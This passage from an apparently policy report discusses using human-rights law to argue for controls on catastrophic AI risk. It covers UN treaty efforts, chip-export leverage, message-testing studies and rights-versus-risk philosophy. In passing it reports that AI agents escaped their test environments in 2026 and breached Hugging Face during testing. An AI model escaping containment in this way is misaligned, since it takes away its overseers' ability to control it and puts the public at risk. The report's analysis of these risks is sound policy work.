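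The wording of the compromise is weak even by UN standards. Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, said that states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028, but avoided the word "negotiate" and dropped "prohibitions and restrictions" at Russia's insistence (Deen, 2026, *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*). The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a binding instrument.

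As of early December 2026, thirteen years after Heyns's report, there is no treaty on autonomous weapons and no formal negotiation of one. Supporters have the votes to start talks in the General Assembly, as opponents of nuclear weapons did in 2016, but have not used them. They may want the armies building these weapons to take part. Rauf thinks that the most committed states are increasingly prepared to negotiate elsewhere, but that they will probably wait to see what the next two years produce.

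The case involves AI but is only loosely about loss of control. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the ICRC, told NPR that letting an algorithm make life-and-death decisions is not something "you can fix with better technology". Her objection applies even to a weapon that works perfectly, whereas people who worry about loss of control would welcome a technical fix.

### An AI treaty without the United States and China

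Some treaties help in proportion to their membership. If a country joins the landmine ban and clears its fields, fewer of its farmers lose their legs, whatever its neighbours do. Loss of control of an AI system is different, because a system that escaped in a country outside the treaty could do damage in every member country.

The United States and China host most of the leading AI developers and have most of the hardware. In 2025 researchers at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, estimated that the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in the AI supercomputers they had identified worldwide, and China about 15 per cent. A treaty that both countries rejected would cover Mistral, Google DeepMind's London laboratories and some smaller developers, but Google could move its London work to California.

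The members' best leverage would be over chips. ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print the most advanced chips, Japanese firms supply other essential equipment and materials, and South Korean companies make much of the specialised memory. If the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea agreed to supply only data centres that accepted safety inspections, they could put real pressure on developers in both superpowers.

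They are unlikely to do it against Washington's wishes. All three rely on American military protection and remain outside the nuclear ban, and South Korea and Japan were among the states that resisted binding rules on autonomous weapons in November. ASML's machines also contain American parts, which gives the US government some control over their export. The largest maker of advanced chips, TSMC, is in Taiwan, which is not a UN member and could not simply sign an ordinary UN treaty. The drafters would have to find a way to include it, as the World Trade Organization did by admitting Taiwan as a separate customs territory.

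Members could also make access to their markets depend on safety. A bloc that included the European Union, India and Brazil could bar a company from selling a model unless outside experts had tested it and the company had reported every escape during development. Companies want those customers, so this might work for commercial products. It would have less effect on models that developers keep for their own research. A rule that applied only to finished products would also not have stopped the Hugging Face breach, which happened during testing.

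A stronger argument for a treaty among willing states is that the technology will spread. Training a model of a given capability tends to get cheaper, so dozens of countries may be able to build a system that only a handful of companies can build a few years earlier. Most members of the nuclear ban had already renounced nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. AI has no equivalent treaty, so a state that promised not to build systems it could not control would be giving up an option it still had. This makes an AI treaty more useful than the nuclear ban in one respect, but it also makes governments that want their own AI industry harder to persuade.

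Only one of the two powers might stay away. In 2025 the General Assembly adopted a resolution on military AI by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. The United States and Russia voted against it, but China neither opposed it nor abstained. The resolution mainly arranged further discussions, so it placed no real constraints on China. China might like the diplomatic credit for joining an AI treaty that the United States had refused, though it would be much less keen on foreign inspectors in its data centres. If China joined, American officials would have a new reason to distrust the treaty.

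A treaty without either country would therefore do little to reduce the risk of losing control over AI in the next few years, unless the chip-making countries joined and were willing to annoy Washington. In the meantime, its members could build the inspection system that a later agreement between the powers would need. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests has never entered into force, because the United States, China and several others have not ratified it, but its monitoring stations were built anyway and have detected all six of North Korea's declared tests. Inspecting AI would be harder, since a seismometer can detect a nuclear explosion from another continent but not a training run. The members would first have to develop their methods in their own data centres.

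## Whether the language persuades people

A warning about AI can make people more worried, lead them to favour a law, or prompt them to act, such as by signing a petition or raising the matter with a minister. A message can achieve one of these without the others, though campaigners often treat them as the same. Researchers have measured action the least, even though it is the outcome that matters most for catastrophic AI risk.

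Tests of AI messaging have mostly compared messages about extinction with messages about subjects such as jobs, children and weapons. Much of the useful evidence on appeals to human rights and future generations comes from campaigns on subjects other than AI.

### Concern

Stories about extinction make people somewhat more worried about it. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run in 2024 with 9,300 Americans and 1,500 Britons. Participants read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI's existential risks, its present harms or its benefits, while a control group read nothing. Those who read about existential risks rated AI as more capable of causing such harm, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale the rise was 0.31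 points, which was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

The experiments tested a common complaint from rights groups, that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. They found no consistent sign of such distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower out of ten, which just missed statistical significance after correction. The third and largest experiment found no such drop. Participants consistently thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones.

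An advocate can therefore probably mention both kinds of danger to the public without one weakening the other. Governments may be different, because a ministry may have the staff for only one AI bill. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, notes that the result leaves open what happens to funding and regulators' attention.

Wilson reported a larger effect from a pilot in which people spent about three minutes on material about catastrophic risk. Afterwards, 79 per cent said they were more concerned and 80 per cent said they were more supportive of federal regulation. However, these figures rely on people's own accounts of how their views changed, and participants can usually guess which answer the researcher wants.

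A real incident may persuade people better than an expert's forecast. In July and August 2026, the American research firm Engagious held focus groups in which conservatives and liberals reacted to scripts about AI risk. The firm's *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that liberals found the July script's warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August the firm replaced the warnings with the story of the Hugging Face breach. Most participants had not heard of it, many were horrified, and talk of catastrophic risk no longer struck them as fearmongering.

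Engagious called the effect sizable but gave no figures, not even the number of participants. It had also changed other parts of the script, for example to acknowledge that the danger sounds like science fiction, so the breach may not explain the whole effect. Still, the finding is useful for a right-to-life campaign, because an incident that helps a lawyer argue that a threat is foreseeable also seems to make listeners more likely to believe in it.

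### Support for a policy

Americans already favoured AI regulation by large margins, so new wording has limited room to raise support. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters, 86 per cent wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) reported that most of 2,702 registered voters preferred stricter rules even when warned that the United States might lose its lead.

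Polls like these are a poor guide to which argument to use. Message tests suggest that talking about children is much better at bringing people into a campaign than talking about superintelligence, but the two subjects can poll almost equally well. A March 2026 survey of 1,004 likely voters, published with *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a campaign statement, found 73 per cent in favour of protecting children from manipulative AI and 69 per cent in favour of prohibiting superintelligence for the time being.

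In the first round of its research, Engagious found that participants backed all six proposed safety measures, including incident reporting and a kill switch, whether or not they worried about catastrophic risk. Conservatives liked the specific measures more than the general idea of regulation. These findings suggest that advocates could spend less time proving that AI might kill everyone and more time describing the proposed measures.

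The best evidence from outside the United States comes from Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents chose between pairs of invented proposals whose features varied at random, which let the researchers estimate how much each feature affected their choices. A proposal that put safety first was 12 percentage points more likely to be chosen than one that put innovation first. The preferences for government over company control, and for international over national rules, were about a quarter as large.

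Chinese respondents, however, preferred national rules, and Americans had no clear preference between national and international ones. In China, even the preference for safety was not statistically significant. An international label may therefore add little to a UN proposal's appeal in the two countries that host most of the leading developers.

Opponents of regulation can use framing too. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) found in an experiment with 2,142 Americans that positive messages about AI's effect on the environment lowered support for regulation. But when Engagious tested its own optimistic script, many participants did not believe its promises about health, food and the economy.

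### Action

Messages about existential risk have done badly in tests of what might move people to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested eighteen messages on 1,063 Americans, who saw them in sets of four and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Of the six themes covered, jobs came first, children also did well, weapons of mass destruction drew modest interest, and existential risk came last.

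The method makes people choose between messages, so it is good at ranking them. It cannot show whether the top-ranked message would work better than no message, because every respondent saw messages. It also did not test whether people would act, since no one had to sign or join anything. Trippenbach and colleagues report a warning sign from their focus groups, where people cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw the risk to their own job as a political issue. Many thought it was up to them to retrain.

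A British trial by Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, came closer to measuring action. In March 2026 the lab randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different harms from AI, and more than a quarter of them signed a real petition for AI regulation. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), an essay by a technology entrepreneur, reports the scores on the lab's index of willingness to act: 100 for environmental harm, 58 for jobs, 38 for damage to relationships and 14 for human extinction.

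A score of 14 does not mean that 14 per cent of those readers acted. The petition figure covers everyone in the trial, so it does not show whether people who read about extinction signed less often than the rest. The rankings also depend on which themes researchers include. Environmental harm ranked first in Britain but was not among the themes in the American test, where jobs ranked first.

The essay also compares two real campaigns. About 300 people came to a PauseAI march in London in February 2026, the group's biggest protest, while more than 1,800 signed a petition against one proposed data centre in Pennsylvania. Marching takes more effort than signing, so the comparison exaggerates the gap, but campaigns over data centres do seem to get people to turn out.

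According to the same essay, anger was the only emotion that predicted action in the British trial, and harm happening now moved people more than harm expected later. "Your government let this company release a system it could not control" gives listeners somebody to be angry with, which a forecast of extinction often does not. The right-to-life argument may therefore have an advantage, but only if the advocate names a culprit and a recent event. An appeal on behalf of people born in 2150 is at a disadvantage because it deliberately directs attention to the distant future.

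*The As-If Machine* (2026) describes an AI tool meant to make distant policy risks feel closer by helping people imagine what those risks would mean for their own lives. The results are consistent with the idea that feeling closer to a risk changes people's opinions, but the researchers measured both together, so they could not establish that one caused the other.

Arguments about national security appeal strongly to some audiences. Trippenbach and colleagues found that messages about weapons of mass destruction did best with Trump voters and the oldest respondents. In Engagious' focus groups, some conservative men feared that American rules would leave China free to carry on. Most of these men supported a binding international agreement, for reasons unrelated to human rights.

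Testing messages can draw criticism. In an open letter, *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, the AI scientist Andrew Ng wrote that he respects people who sincerely fear extinction but objects to organisations that survey the public to find out which messages will turn it against AI. A campaign that switched from talking about extinction to talking about human rights because of such tests would be open to the same criticism.

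### Rights language in other campaigns

The best-known experiment on human rights messages, *Human Rights Organizations as Agents of Change* (McEntire, Leiby and Krain, 2015), compared three ways of making a rights appeal, using a campaign against sleep deprivation in interrogations. One version gave information, another told a victim's story, and a third urged people to act. A control group saw no campaign material. All three versions were better at changing opinions than at getting people to act. The personal story worked most consistently, and it made people more willing to join a campaign to end the practice.

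In *How combining framing strategies affects human rights micromobilization*, the same researchers tested whether combining several approaches helps a campaign. The combination did neither better nor worse than a single personal story, which is mildly reassuring for an advocate who wants to add other material to a victim's story.

Advocates who present catastrophic AI risk as a human rights issue have trouble finding a victim to point to. OpenGlobalRights' *Human rights lab* explains that the more empathy people feel for a victim, the more likely they are to see a practice as a rights violation and to act against it. Nobody has yet died in a loss of control over AI. The Hugging Face breach harmed a technology company, and few people feel much empathy for a company. Advocates can tell true stories about people whom chatbots have harmed, but those would mainly support rules for chatbots. The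 closest they can come to a true story about a catastrophe is a realistic account of someone who would be in danger, such as a patient on a ventilator during a long power cut.

These experiments do not show whether rights language persuades people more than other language does. Bloemraad, Silva and Voss (2016) made a more direct comparison in *Rights, Economics, or Family?*, which tested arguments for legalising undocumented immigrants on Californian voters. The arguments appealed to rights, to the economy or to keeping families together. The human rights argument did not increase support for legalisation. The family argument produced the largest change, but only among conservatives, and some arguments persuaded one group but alienated another.

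Appeals to international law can also backfire. *A Nationalist Backlash to International Refugee Law* (Cope and Crabtree, 2020) describes a survey experiment in Turkey in which people became less supportive of accepting refugees after reading that their government had a legal obligation to do so. The backlash might be weaker for AI regulation, which requires much less of ordinary people than taking in refugees does. But a recommendation from a committee in Geneva is unlikely to make Americans who resent foreign institutions more supportive of an AI law.

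### Appeals to posterity

Thinking about posterity can make people more generous, at least briefly. In *How Will I Be Remembered?* (2015), Zaval, Markowitz and Weber asked some of their American participants to write briefly about what they wanted future generations to remember them for. Those participants then gave more of a bonus payment to an environmental charity than a control group did. They also expressed stronger beliefs about climate change and stronger intentions to help the environment.

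A much larger experiment, reported in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024), had less encouraging results. It tested eleven short exercises on 59,440 people in 63 countries. Writing a letter to a member of a future generation raised support for climate policy the most, but by only 2.6 per cent. The researchers also gave participants a tedious task that paid for real trees to be planted. None of the exercises made people do more of it, and several made them do less.

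So the posterity appeal may slightly increase people's support for a policy without increasing their effort. The donation in the smaller study was a real action, but participants gave from money they had just received. Both experiments also asked people to write something themselves, which is more engaging than listening to a delegate read a paragraph of a UN declaration.

It is also unclear how well the legacy appeal would transfer to AI. It could suit a warning about extinction well, because people who want to be remembered kindly need somebody to survive them. But few people would think of an incident-reporting law as their legacy, while planting trees is a familiar way to leave something behind.

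### Diplomats and other officials

A diplomat's own opinion affects their vote less than an ordinary voter's does, because delegates usually speak and vote on instructions from their capital. They also prefer wording that their government has accepted before. A delegate might find a speech about extinction terrifying and still vote against the resolution, so the person to persuade may be a ministry official at home who never heard the speech.

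Joshua Kertzer (2022), in *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior*, combined 162 pairs of results from experiments that had given the same treatment to political elites and to ordinary people. He concluded that political scientists exaggerate the differences between how the two groups make decisions. The experiments on the public therefore shouldn't be dismissed, but officials who react to a survey question much as the public does may still vote differently when they are under instructions.

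Officials may also favour safety over innovation less strongly than the public does. Most diplomats have high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs, and Lundgren and Tallberg found that respondents with these characteristics had a weaker preference for safety than other people.

The largest field experiment on officials and AI policy took place in the United States. *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* describes emails sent with an AI think tank to more than 7,300 state legislative offices. Some contained a story, some contained expert information, and others only described the organisation. One story was about competition with China, and another was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. According to The Living Library, stories raised engagement by 30 per cent compared with the basic description, and did about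 as well as expert information. Engagement meant clicking a link, or registering for or attending a webinar, which a legislator's assistant can do without committing anyone to a position.

Diplomats at the UN are harder to reach. Aronow, Offer-Westort and colleagues (2017), in *Information and access to United Nations diplomatic missions*, emailed them offers of information about either other missions or world affairs. The offer about other missions drew nearly 45 per cent more expressions of interest, a difference of only 3.3 percentage points, which implies response rates of roughly 11 and 7 per cent. If the pattern is real, an advocate might have more success telling a delegation what other delegations plan to say than sending it a better argument.

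Other evidence suggests that it matters who backs a proposal. *Multilateralism and use of force* (2019) summarises research in which American foreign policy elites responded more than the public did to multilateral backing for military action, likely because it offered legitimacy and the prospect of sharing the burden. For AI, this would favour recruiting respected sponsors before refining the wording.

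Extinction language may do better in private meetings with politicians than in leaflets. The essay *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* advises against using it with the public. But the essay also credits a three-person team at ControlAI, a British campaign group, with using it to persuade more than a hundred parliamentarians to back AI safety measures publicly. Nobody knows how many would have backed them after hearing a different argument, but the result is evidence against the idea that politicians always laugh at the subject.

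Negotiators removed the rights of future generations from the 2024 Declaration and kept their "needs and interests", so words that sound stronger to an audience can be harder for governments to accept. Researchers could use the UN General Debate Corpus, a collection of leaders' annual speeches to the General Assembly that Baturo, Dasandi and Mikhaylov introduced in 2017, to track how often governments connect AI with human rights or extinction. That would show whether the language is spreading, but leaders often repeat fashionable phrases without changing policy.

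### The missing experiment

A better test would make the same request to officials in different words and see what they did. The request could be modest:

> We ask your government to support a rule that developers of advanced AI must report any escape from a test environment to a public authority within 72 hours.

Each official would receive this request with one of three introductions:

- "In the Pact for the Future, governments warned of catastrophic and existential risks. Losing control of advanced AI could end human life."
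- "Under Article 6 of the ICCPR, states must protect people's lives from foreseeable threats. Losing control of advanced AI could kill many people."
- "In the Declaration on Future Generations, governments pledged to mitigate the risks of new technologies. Losing control of advanced AI could harm people for generations."

All three introductions cite a UN text. If only the rights version did, and it persuaded the most officials, the result would not show whether they had responded to the right to life or to a familiar document. A fourth group should receive the request with no introduction, to show whether any of the arguments helps. Officials from countries that have not joined the ICCPR would need a separate analysis, since the second introduction describes a duty their governments have not accepted.

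The officials should come from every UN region. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that wealthy countries' focus on existential risk can minimise future suffering while ignoring present suffering. A delegate from Nairobi might therefore react differently from one in The Hague. Recruiting them is difficult but possible. Duck of Minerva's *Elite Experiments* (2021) describes how one researcher obtained a representative sample at NATO by contacting all 28 delegations.

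The main obstacle is the small number of missions. The UN has 193 member states, so four groups would have about 48 missions each. If 10 per cent of missions responded to the plain request, then by a standard calculation one of the introductions would have to raise that to about 33 per cent for the experiment to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect. Few messages have an effect that large. Researchers could instead recruit 1,200 officials from foreign, justice and technology ministries, which would let them detect a rise to about 18 per cent if the officials responded independently. But colleagues in one government talk to each other, so detecting a rise of that size would require more than 1,200 people.

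The outcome should be something that requires effort from the official. Rating a message as "convincing" takes none, and a friendly reply takes only a minute. Asking the capital for permission to support the rule in public takes time and uses up some goodwill. A good main measure would be whether the government then asks for the rule in its statement at the Global Dialogue in New York in May 2027. The researchers could also record replies and meetings to see where interest stops.

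The request would have to be a genuine one from a real organisation, because wasting diplomats' time on a fake proposal would be unethical and would make them less willing to answer later requests. Delegates might also compare letters and discover the experiment. Afterwards, the researchers should interview some of the delegates who said no and ask whether a different argument would have helped, or whether their instructions had already decided their answer.

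## What is lost or changed in the reframing

If the Human Rights Committee found that a government had violated the right to life by leaving a frontier AI developer unsupervised, advocates would have won a very hard legal argument. But the finding would leave out much of the message many of them began with, roughly that AI might kill everyone and that preventing this should come before almost anything else. Some of what replaced that message would help their opponents.

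### A small chance of eight billion deaths

People who worry about extinction often multiply its probability by the number of people it would kill. If there is a 1 per cent chance that AI kills all eight billion people alive, the expected number of deaths is 80 million. Engineers and safety analysts make similar calculations. According to *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, "risk" in professional analysis often means the probability of an unwanted event multiplied by a measure of how bad it would be.

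Suppose a government can afford either to repair a dam that will otherwise collapse and kill a thousand people or to remove the 1 per cent danger from AI, but not both. Removing the danger from AI would save 80,000 times as many lives in expectation. Somebody who reasons from individual rights may instead compare people one at a time. Each of the thousand faces certain death, while each of the eight billion faces a 1 per cent chance of it, so nobody in the larger group has as strong a claim to help. On the strictest version of this view, the government should repair the dam first, however many people AI threatens.

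Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, reached a similar conclusion with an example about AI. A philanthropist can pay for treatment that will almost certainly save ten dying patients, or fund research that halves a one-in-a-million risk of an AI catastrophe in a country of 100 million people. The research saves fifty lives in expectation. But Curran points out that the catastrophe either kills 100 million people or doesn't happen, so the philanthropist can't tell the ten patients that fifty others will probably live because of their deaths. The government in the dam example has the same problem, because if it chooses AI, there is a 99 per cent chance that it lets a thousand people die and saves nobody.

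A more moderate view lets many weaker claims outweigh a stronger one if the weaker claims are serious enough. Curran decides which claims qualify by asking what risks one person would be obliged to take for another. A passer-by ought to cross a road to help a choking child, despite a tiny chance of a fatal accident. Curran infers that a tiny risk of death does not count against a near-certain death, so the ten patients still come first.

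The result may be different at 1 per cent. That is 20,000 times the reduction in risk that each person gets from the research in Curran's example, and many people would say that nobody has to cross a road with a one-in-a-hundred chance of dying. If they are right, the eight billion claims count, and together they easily outweigh the thousand. But few policies could remove the whole danger. A treaty that cut it from 1 per cent to 0.99 per cent would save 800,000 lives in expectation, but would reduce each person's risk by only one in ten thousand. That treaty would be much harder to defend by appealing to individual claims than by appealing to the expected number of lives saved.

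These examples are about whom to help, whereas a right-to-life complaint about AI is mainly about companies that create a danger and governments that let them. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, asks whether people have a right not to be put at risk. If somebody plays Russian roulette on a sleeping man and the gun doesn't fire, this still seems to violate his rights. Making toast also puts the neighbours at risk, since it could start a fatal fire, but it doesn't violate their rights.

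The obvious solution is to set a threshold, so that a risk violates a right only if it is high enough. Any threshold low enough to cover ordinary industrial dangers would surely also cover a 1 per cent chance of death. Each person on Earth would then have a serious complaint, and the argument would not depend on adding up eight billion small ones.

Setting a probability threshold for rights violations gives odd results when the probabilities are lower. Smith discusses a man who can dump a toxic chemical in a pond, exposing one neighbour to a one-in-a-thousand chance of harm, or in a river, exposing a million people to a one-in-a-million chance each. If the threshold lies between those two figures, he violates a right only by using the pond, although using the river is far more likely to harm somebody. Smith instead asks whether the harm would need a special explanation. A death in a game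 of Russian roulette needs none, even if the player picked the gun from thousands that were mostly empty. A neighbour's death from someone making toast would need one, because something else must have gone wrong, such as a gas leak.

On Smith's account, a risk depends on how much special explanation the event would need, which suits AI because nobody knows the probability of a catastrophe. AI models escaped their test environments several times in 2026, so another escape would need little explanation. Human extinction would still need one, unless one believes that a system much more capable than people would tend to cause it once people lost control of the system. On this account, people already have a good complaint about poor containment, but the complaint about extinction depends on a disputed view of how such systems would behave.

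Philosophers have argued about rights and risk for half a century. In *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, McCarthy notes that Robert Nozick saw "serious" problems for natural rights theories, and that Dennis McKerlie thought no adequate theory of rights could explain the facts about risk. As Smith describes it, McCarthy's own view is that every risk infringes a right, but good enough reasons can justify the infringement. Even the small risk from making toast would then infringe a right, which seems to trivialize rights. But a government defending a dangerous industry has to justify risk in a similar way.

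The reframing most clearly loses the argument from very small probabilities. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, calculates that a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on". A human rights lawyer would struggle to use a one-in-a-million risk to each client. But Häggström is also unwilling to forbid a product on that calculation alone, because multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous harms can justify almost anything. He puts the actual danger in double-digit percentages, where expected-value and human rights reasoning mostly lead to the same conclusion.

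Rights language also makes room for consent, which expected value leaves out. Häggström imagines a taxi driver who asks the passengers whether to jump an opening drawbridge, which would save five minutes at a 1 per cent risk of killing everyone in the car. AI companies have not asked the eight billion people whose lives they may be risking, and people can understand that complaint without accepting any forecast. Giving every person a veto would stop nearly all large projects, so Häggström argues for democratic consent by well-informed voters.

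### Dying out and being extinct

A right-to-life claim covers the people AI would kill. Many people who fear extinction also see a loss in everything that would never happen afterwards. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, separates these concerns by distinguishing "Going Extinct", the process in which humanity dies out, from "Being Extinct", the state of the world when nobody is left.

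Some philosophers hold what Torres calls an equivalence view, that extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths it involves. Others hold a further-loss view, that the absence of humanity is bad as well. Torres quotes Peter Singer, Nick Beckstead and Matthew Wage, who once wrote that the worst thing about extinction "is that there would be no future generations".

On an equivalence view, Parfit's war that kills everyone is worse than his war that kills 99 per cent of humanity only because it kills another 80 million people. On a further-loss view, it is also worse because the survivors' descendants will never live. Torres cites the astronomer Carl Sagan's estimate that there would be 500 trillion future people if humanity lasts another ten million years.

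In practice, an advocate who relies on the right to life adopts the equivalence view. This can change which policies look worthwhile. A sealed refuge for ten thousand people would save about one person in 800,000, so it would do little for anyone's right to life. On a further-loss view, it might be one of the best things a government could build, because those ten thousand could repopulate the world.

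The right to life also offers little protection if humanity loses its future without anyone being killed. Torres imagines a superintelligence that persuades everyone to stop having children, so the species dies out over 120 years. A more plausible example is a world where people live comfortably but can never regain control of the systems that run it. Many researchers would call that an existential catastrophe. A lawyer would have to look beyond the right to life in Article 6 of the ICCPR, perhaps to Article 25, which gives citizens the right to take part in public affairs.

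In most other cases, an advocate loses little by leaving out future people. Torres holds an equivalence view and still wants strong measures against catastrophe. Häggström sees much merit in the longtermist case but now considers it "an impractical detour" when AI might kill everyone by 2030. William MacAskill, one of the best-known longtermists, used a cost estimate to make a similar point in *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025), an online discussion. American officials value a statistical life at about $10 million, based on what people will pay to reduce their own risk of death. He calculated that, at that rate, Americans would pay more than $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1 percentage point chance of a catastrophe that killed everyone in the country. That sum includes no future people, though he didn't expect anybody to spend that much.

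Leaving out the lost future also avoids a fight over priorities. AlgorithmWatch, a European group that studies automated decisions, illustrates longtermism with the idea that reducing the chance of extinction matters more than building a hospital. Moreno (2022), in *Does longtermism depend on questionable forms of aggregation?*, compares a charity that distributes mosquito nets with research on making AI safe. If numbers of people don't count, she argues, the focus should probably be on the near to medium term. That conclusion is a weak objection to work on a danger that many researchers expect within a decade or two, though it would be a more serious objection to spending on threats a thousand years away.

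The right to life also closes a loophole left by broad definitions of "humanity." Torres points out that some longtermists include artificial successors in the term. On that definition, humanity might technically survive even if an AI killed every living person and took our place. Article 6 protects human beings, so a government could hardly justify their deaths by pointing to the well-being of their successors.

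### What a system can do and what people do with it

Human rights assessors usually start from a use, such as a police force's plan to buy facial recognition, and ask whom it will affect. When a new AI model is still in training, it has no customers and nobody is using it to make decisions about people. There would be very little for them to evaluate, although this may be when people lose control of the model. The agents that reached Hugging Face in July 2026, for example, were being tested.

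Developers' own safety tests start from what a model can do. Häggström describes the first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from 2023, under which the company would test a model's abilities in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and acting autonomously. Without needing to know who the users would be, the company would rate each area from low to critical, take the highest rating as the model's overall risk, and decide on that basis whether it could release the model.

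Existing prohibitions mostly concern how AI is used. The Next Web pointed out that the bans in the EU's AI Act all cover ways of applying AI to people, such as social scoring and emotion recognition in schools, and that none limits a system's capabilities. (The Act does place other duties on developers of very capable models, and uses training compute as a rough guide to capability.) The UN human rights office's June 2026 report has a similar emphasis. It recommends a public register of AI systems in government and a right to contest decisions made with AI, according to CADE. Both proposals are sensible, but neither would have helped Hugging Face.

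This emphasis comes more from habit than from law. In a United Nations resolution largely about privacy, governments acknowledged the need for due diligence in the "conception, design" and further development of new technologies, as well as in their use. *UN rights chief* (Sharma, 2026) likewise reports Türk's view that human rights provide a framework for developing AI safely. The European Court of Human Rights has required governments to regulate hazardous industries before an accident, and a government's duty to regulate a reservoir would not depend on who was "using" it. Türk himself applied a capability test when he called a system "too powerful" if it escapes its testing environment.

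An advocate can ask for a rule that covers "any model able to operate outside its developer's control, whether or not the developer has released it". Without the last phrase, officials may assume the rule applies only to products.

Assessing models one at a time would also let the risk build up. Häggström discusses the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who said he would accept up to a 2 per cent chance of extinction from continued AI development as a whole. If a regulator instead allowed 2 per cent for each new model, the chance that humanity survived 35 releases would be 0.98³⁵, or about 49 per cent.

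Human rights due diligence may suit repeated small chances of disaster better than a product-by-product test, because the UN human rights office wants it to be continuous and to account for cumulative harms. The office was thinking of harms such as entrenched discrimination, but a regulator could apply the same method to these risks.

### One right among many

Human rights lawyers describe rights as indivisible, meaning that a government may not uphold some and neglect others. In its 2023 resolution on digital technologies, the UN Human Rights Council recalled the "universality, indivisibility, interdependence and interrelatedness" of all human rights. An advocate who thinks preventing extinction should come first therefore has to share the agenda with people working on privacy, employment and discrimination.

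In Türk's letter of September 2026, the human rights framing dilutes the message about catastrophic risk less than a sceptic might expect. A group that cared only about loss of control could support nearly every specific request in the letter, from incident reports to limits on AI systems that redesign themselves. The wider range of rights appears mainly in Türk's reasons for acting. Global Issues reported that he wanted governments to judge AI primarily by its effect on human rights, and that he defined AI safety as actively protecting people, communities, institutions and future generations as well as keeping humanity alive. If a legislature wrote that definition into law, a small regulator could meet its legal duty while spending its first year on software used to screen job applicants instead of on catastrophic risk.

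Türk also had the advantage of writing alone. Dozens of governments negotiate a Council resolution, and a few themes can grow into a long list that leaves out the original concern, as happened with the Declaration on Future Generations. An official's priorities can change too, as Türk's did between February and September 2026.

Advocates can argue from human rights law that indivisible rights are not equally urgent in every situation. The Human Rights Committee calls the right to life "the supreme right". A campaign can ask for action on mass deaths first without suggesting that privacy is unimportant.

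A longer list of concerns, including disinformation and employment, may also help to prevent a catastrophe. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts a sudden catastrophe caused by a very advanced system with an "accumulative" one, in which smaller, connected disruptions gradually push society past critical thresholds. For example, AI-generated lies might weaken trust in elections while cyberattacks damage banks and job losses add to public anger, leaving governments unable to cope with the next shock. Work on disinformation and employment would help to prevent a catastrophe of this kind. It would do little to prevent an abrupt loss of control, so people who expect one have good reason to worry about where inspectors are assigned.

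Some of the scientists most worried about extinction accept a broader agenda. Yoshua Bengio, for example, joined Mary Robinson and other public figures in a declaration stating that AI safety "must be broadened to include its social, political, and economic impact". The Elders, a group of former leaders, published the declaration.

### Rights that favour deployment

Opponents of regulation can also cite human rights. The 1966 International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights recognises everyone's right to health and right to "enjoy the benefits of scientific progress". China has ratified the treaty, while the United States has only signed it, so Chinese diplomats are better placed than American ones to cite a right to AI's benefits.

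UN texts offer plenty of support to those who stress the benefits of AI. A 2021 UN resolution recognised the role of digital technologies in protecting public health, promoting inclusive education and bridging digital divides. In remarks carried by ReliefWeb, Türk said that these technologies can advance the rights to health and education. His September letter also said that AI might help to cure diseases and deal with climate change.

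A government that disliked a proposal for strict controls on AI training could put these points together with a warning about surveillance:

> My delegation supports the right to life, which is why we cannot support this text. Patients are waiting for medicines that AI could help discover, and everyone has the right to share in the benefits of science. The text would also make cloud companies tell governments what their customers, including journalists and dissidents, are computing.

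This is a good speech, and an advocate who has appealed to human rights for months can't dismiss it as irrelevant. Its point about medicines is the easier to answer. Drug companies have to test their products before selling them, and hardly anyone thinks this violates the right to health. A rule aimed at systems that might escape human control could also exempt most medical software. Still, the advocate should admit that a long delay to a general-purpose model could lead to deaths.

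The point about surveillance is stronger, because to enforce limits on AI training, governments would need to know who has large numbers of advanced chips and roughly what they are doing with them. Irene Khan, the UN expert on freedom of expression, argued in June 2026 that states increasingly use national security laws and surveillance technologies in ways that affect free expression, according to CADE's *UN Special Rapporteur addresses state and corporate power* (2026). A government could easily use an AI safety law as another excuse for such surveillance.

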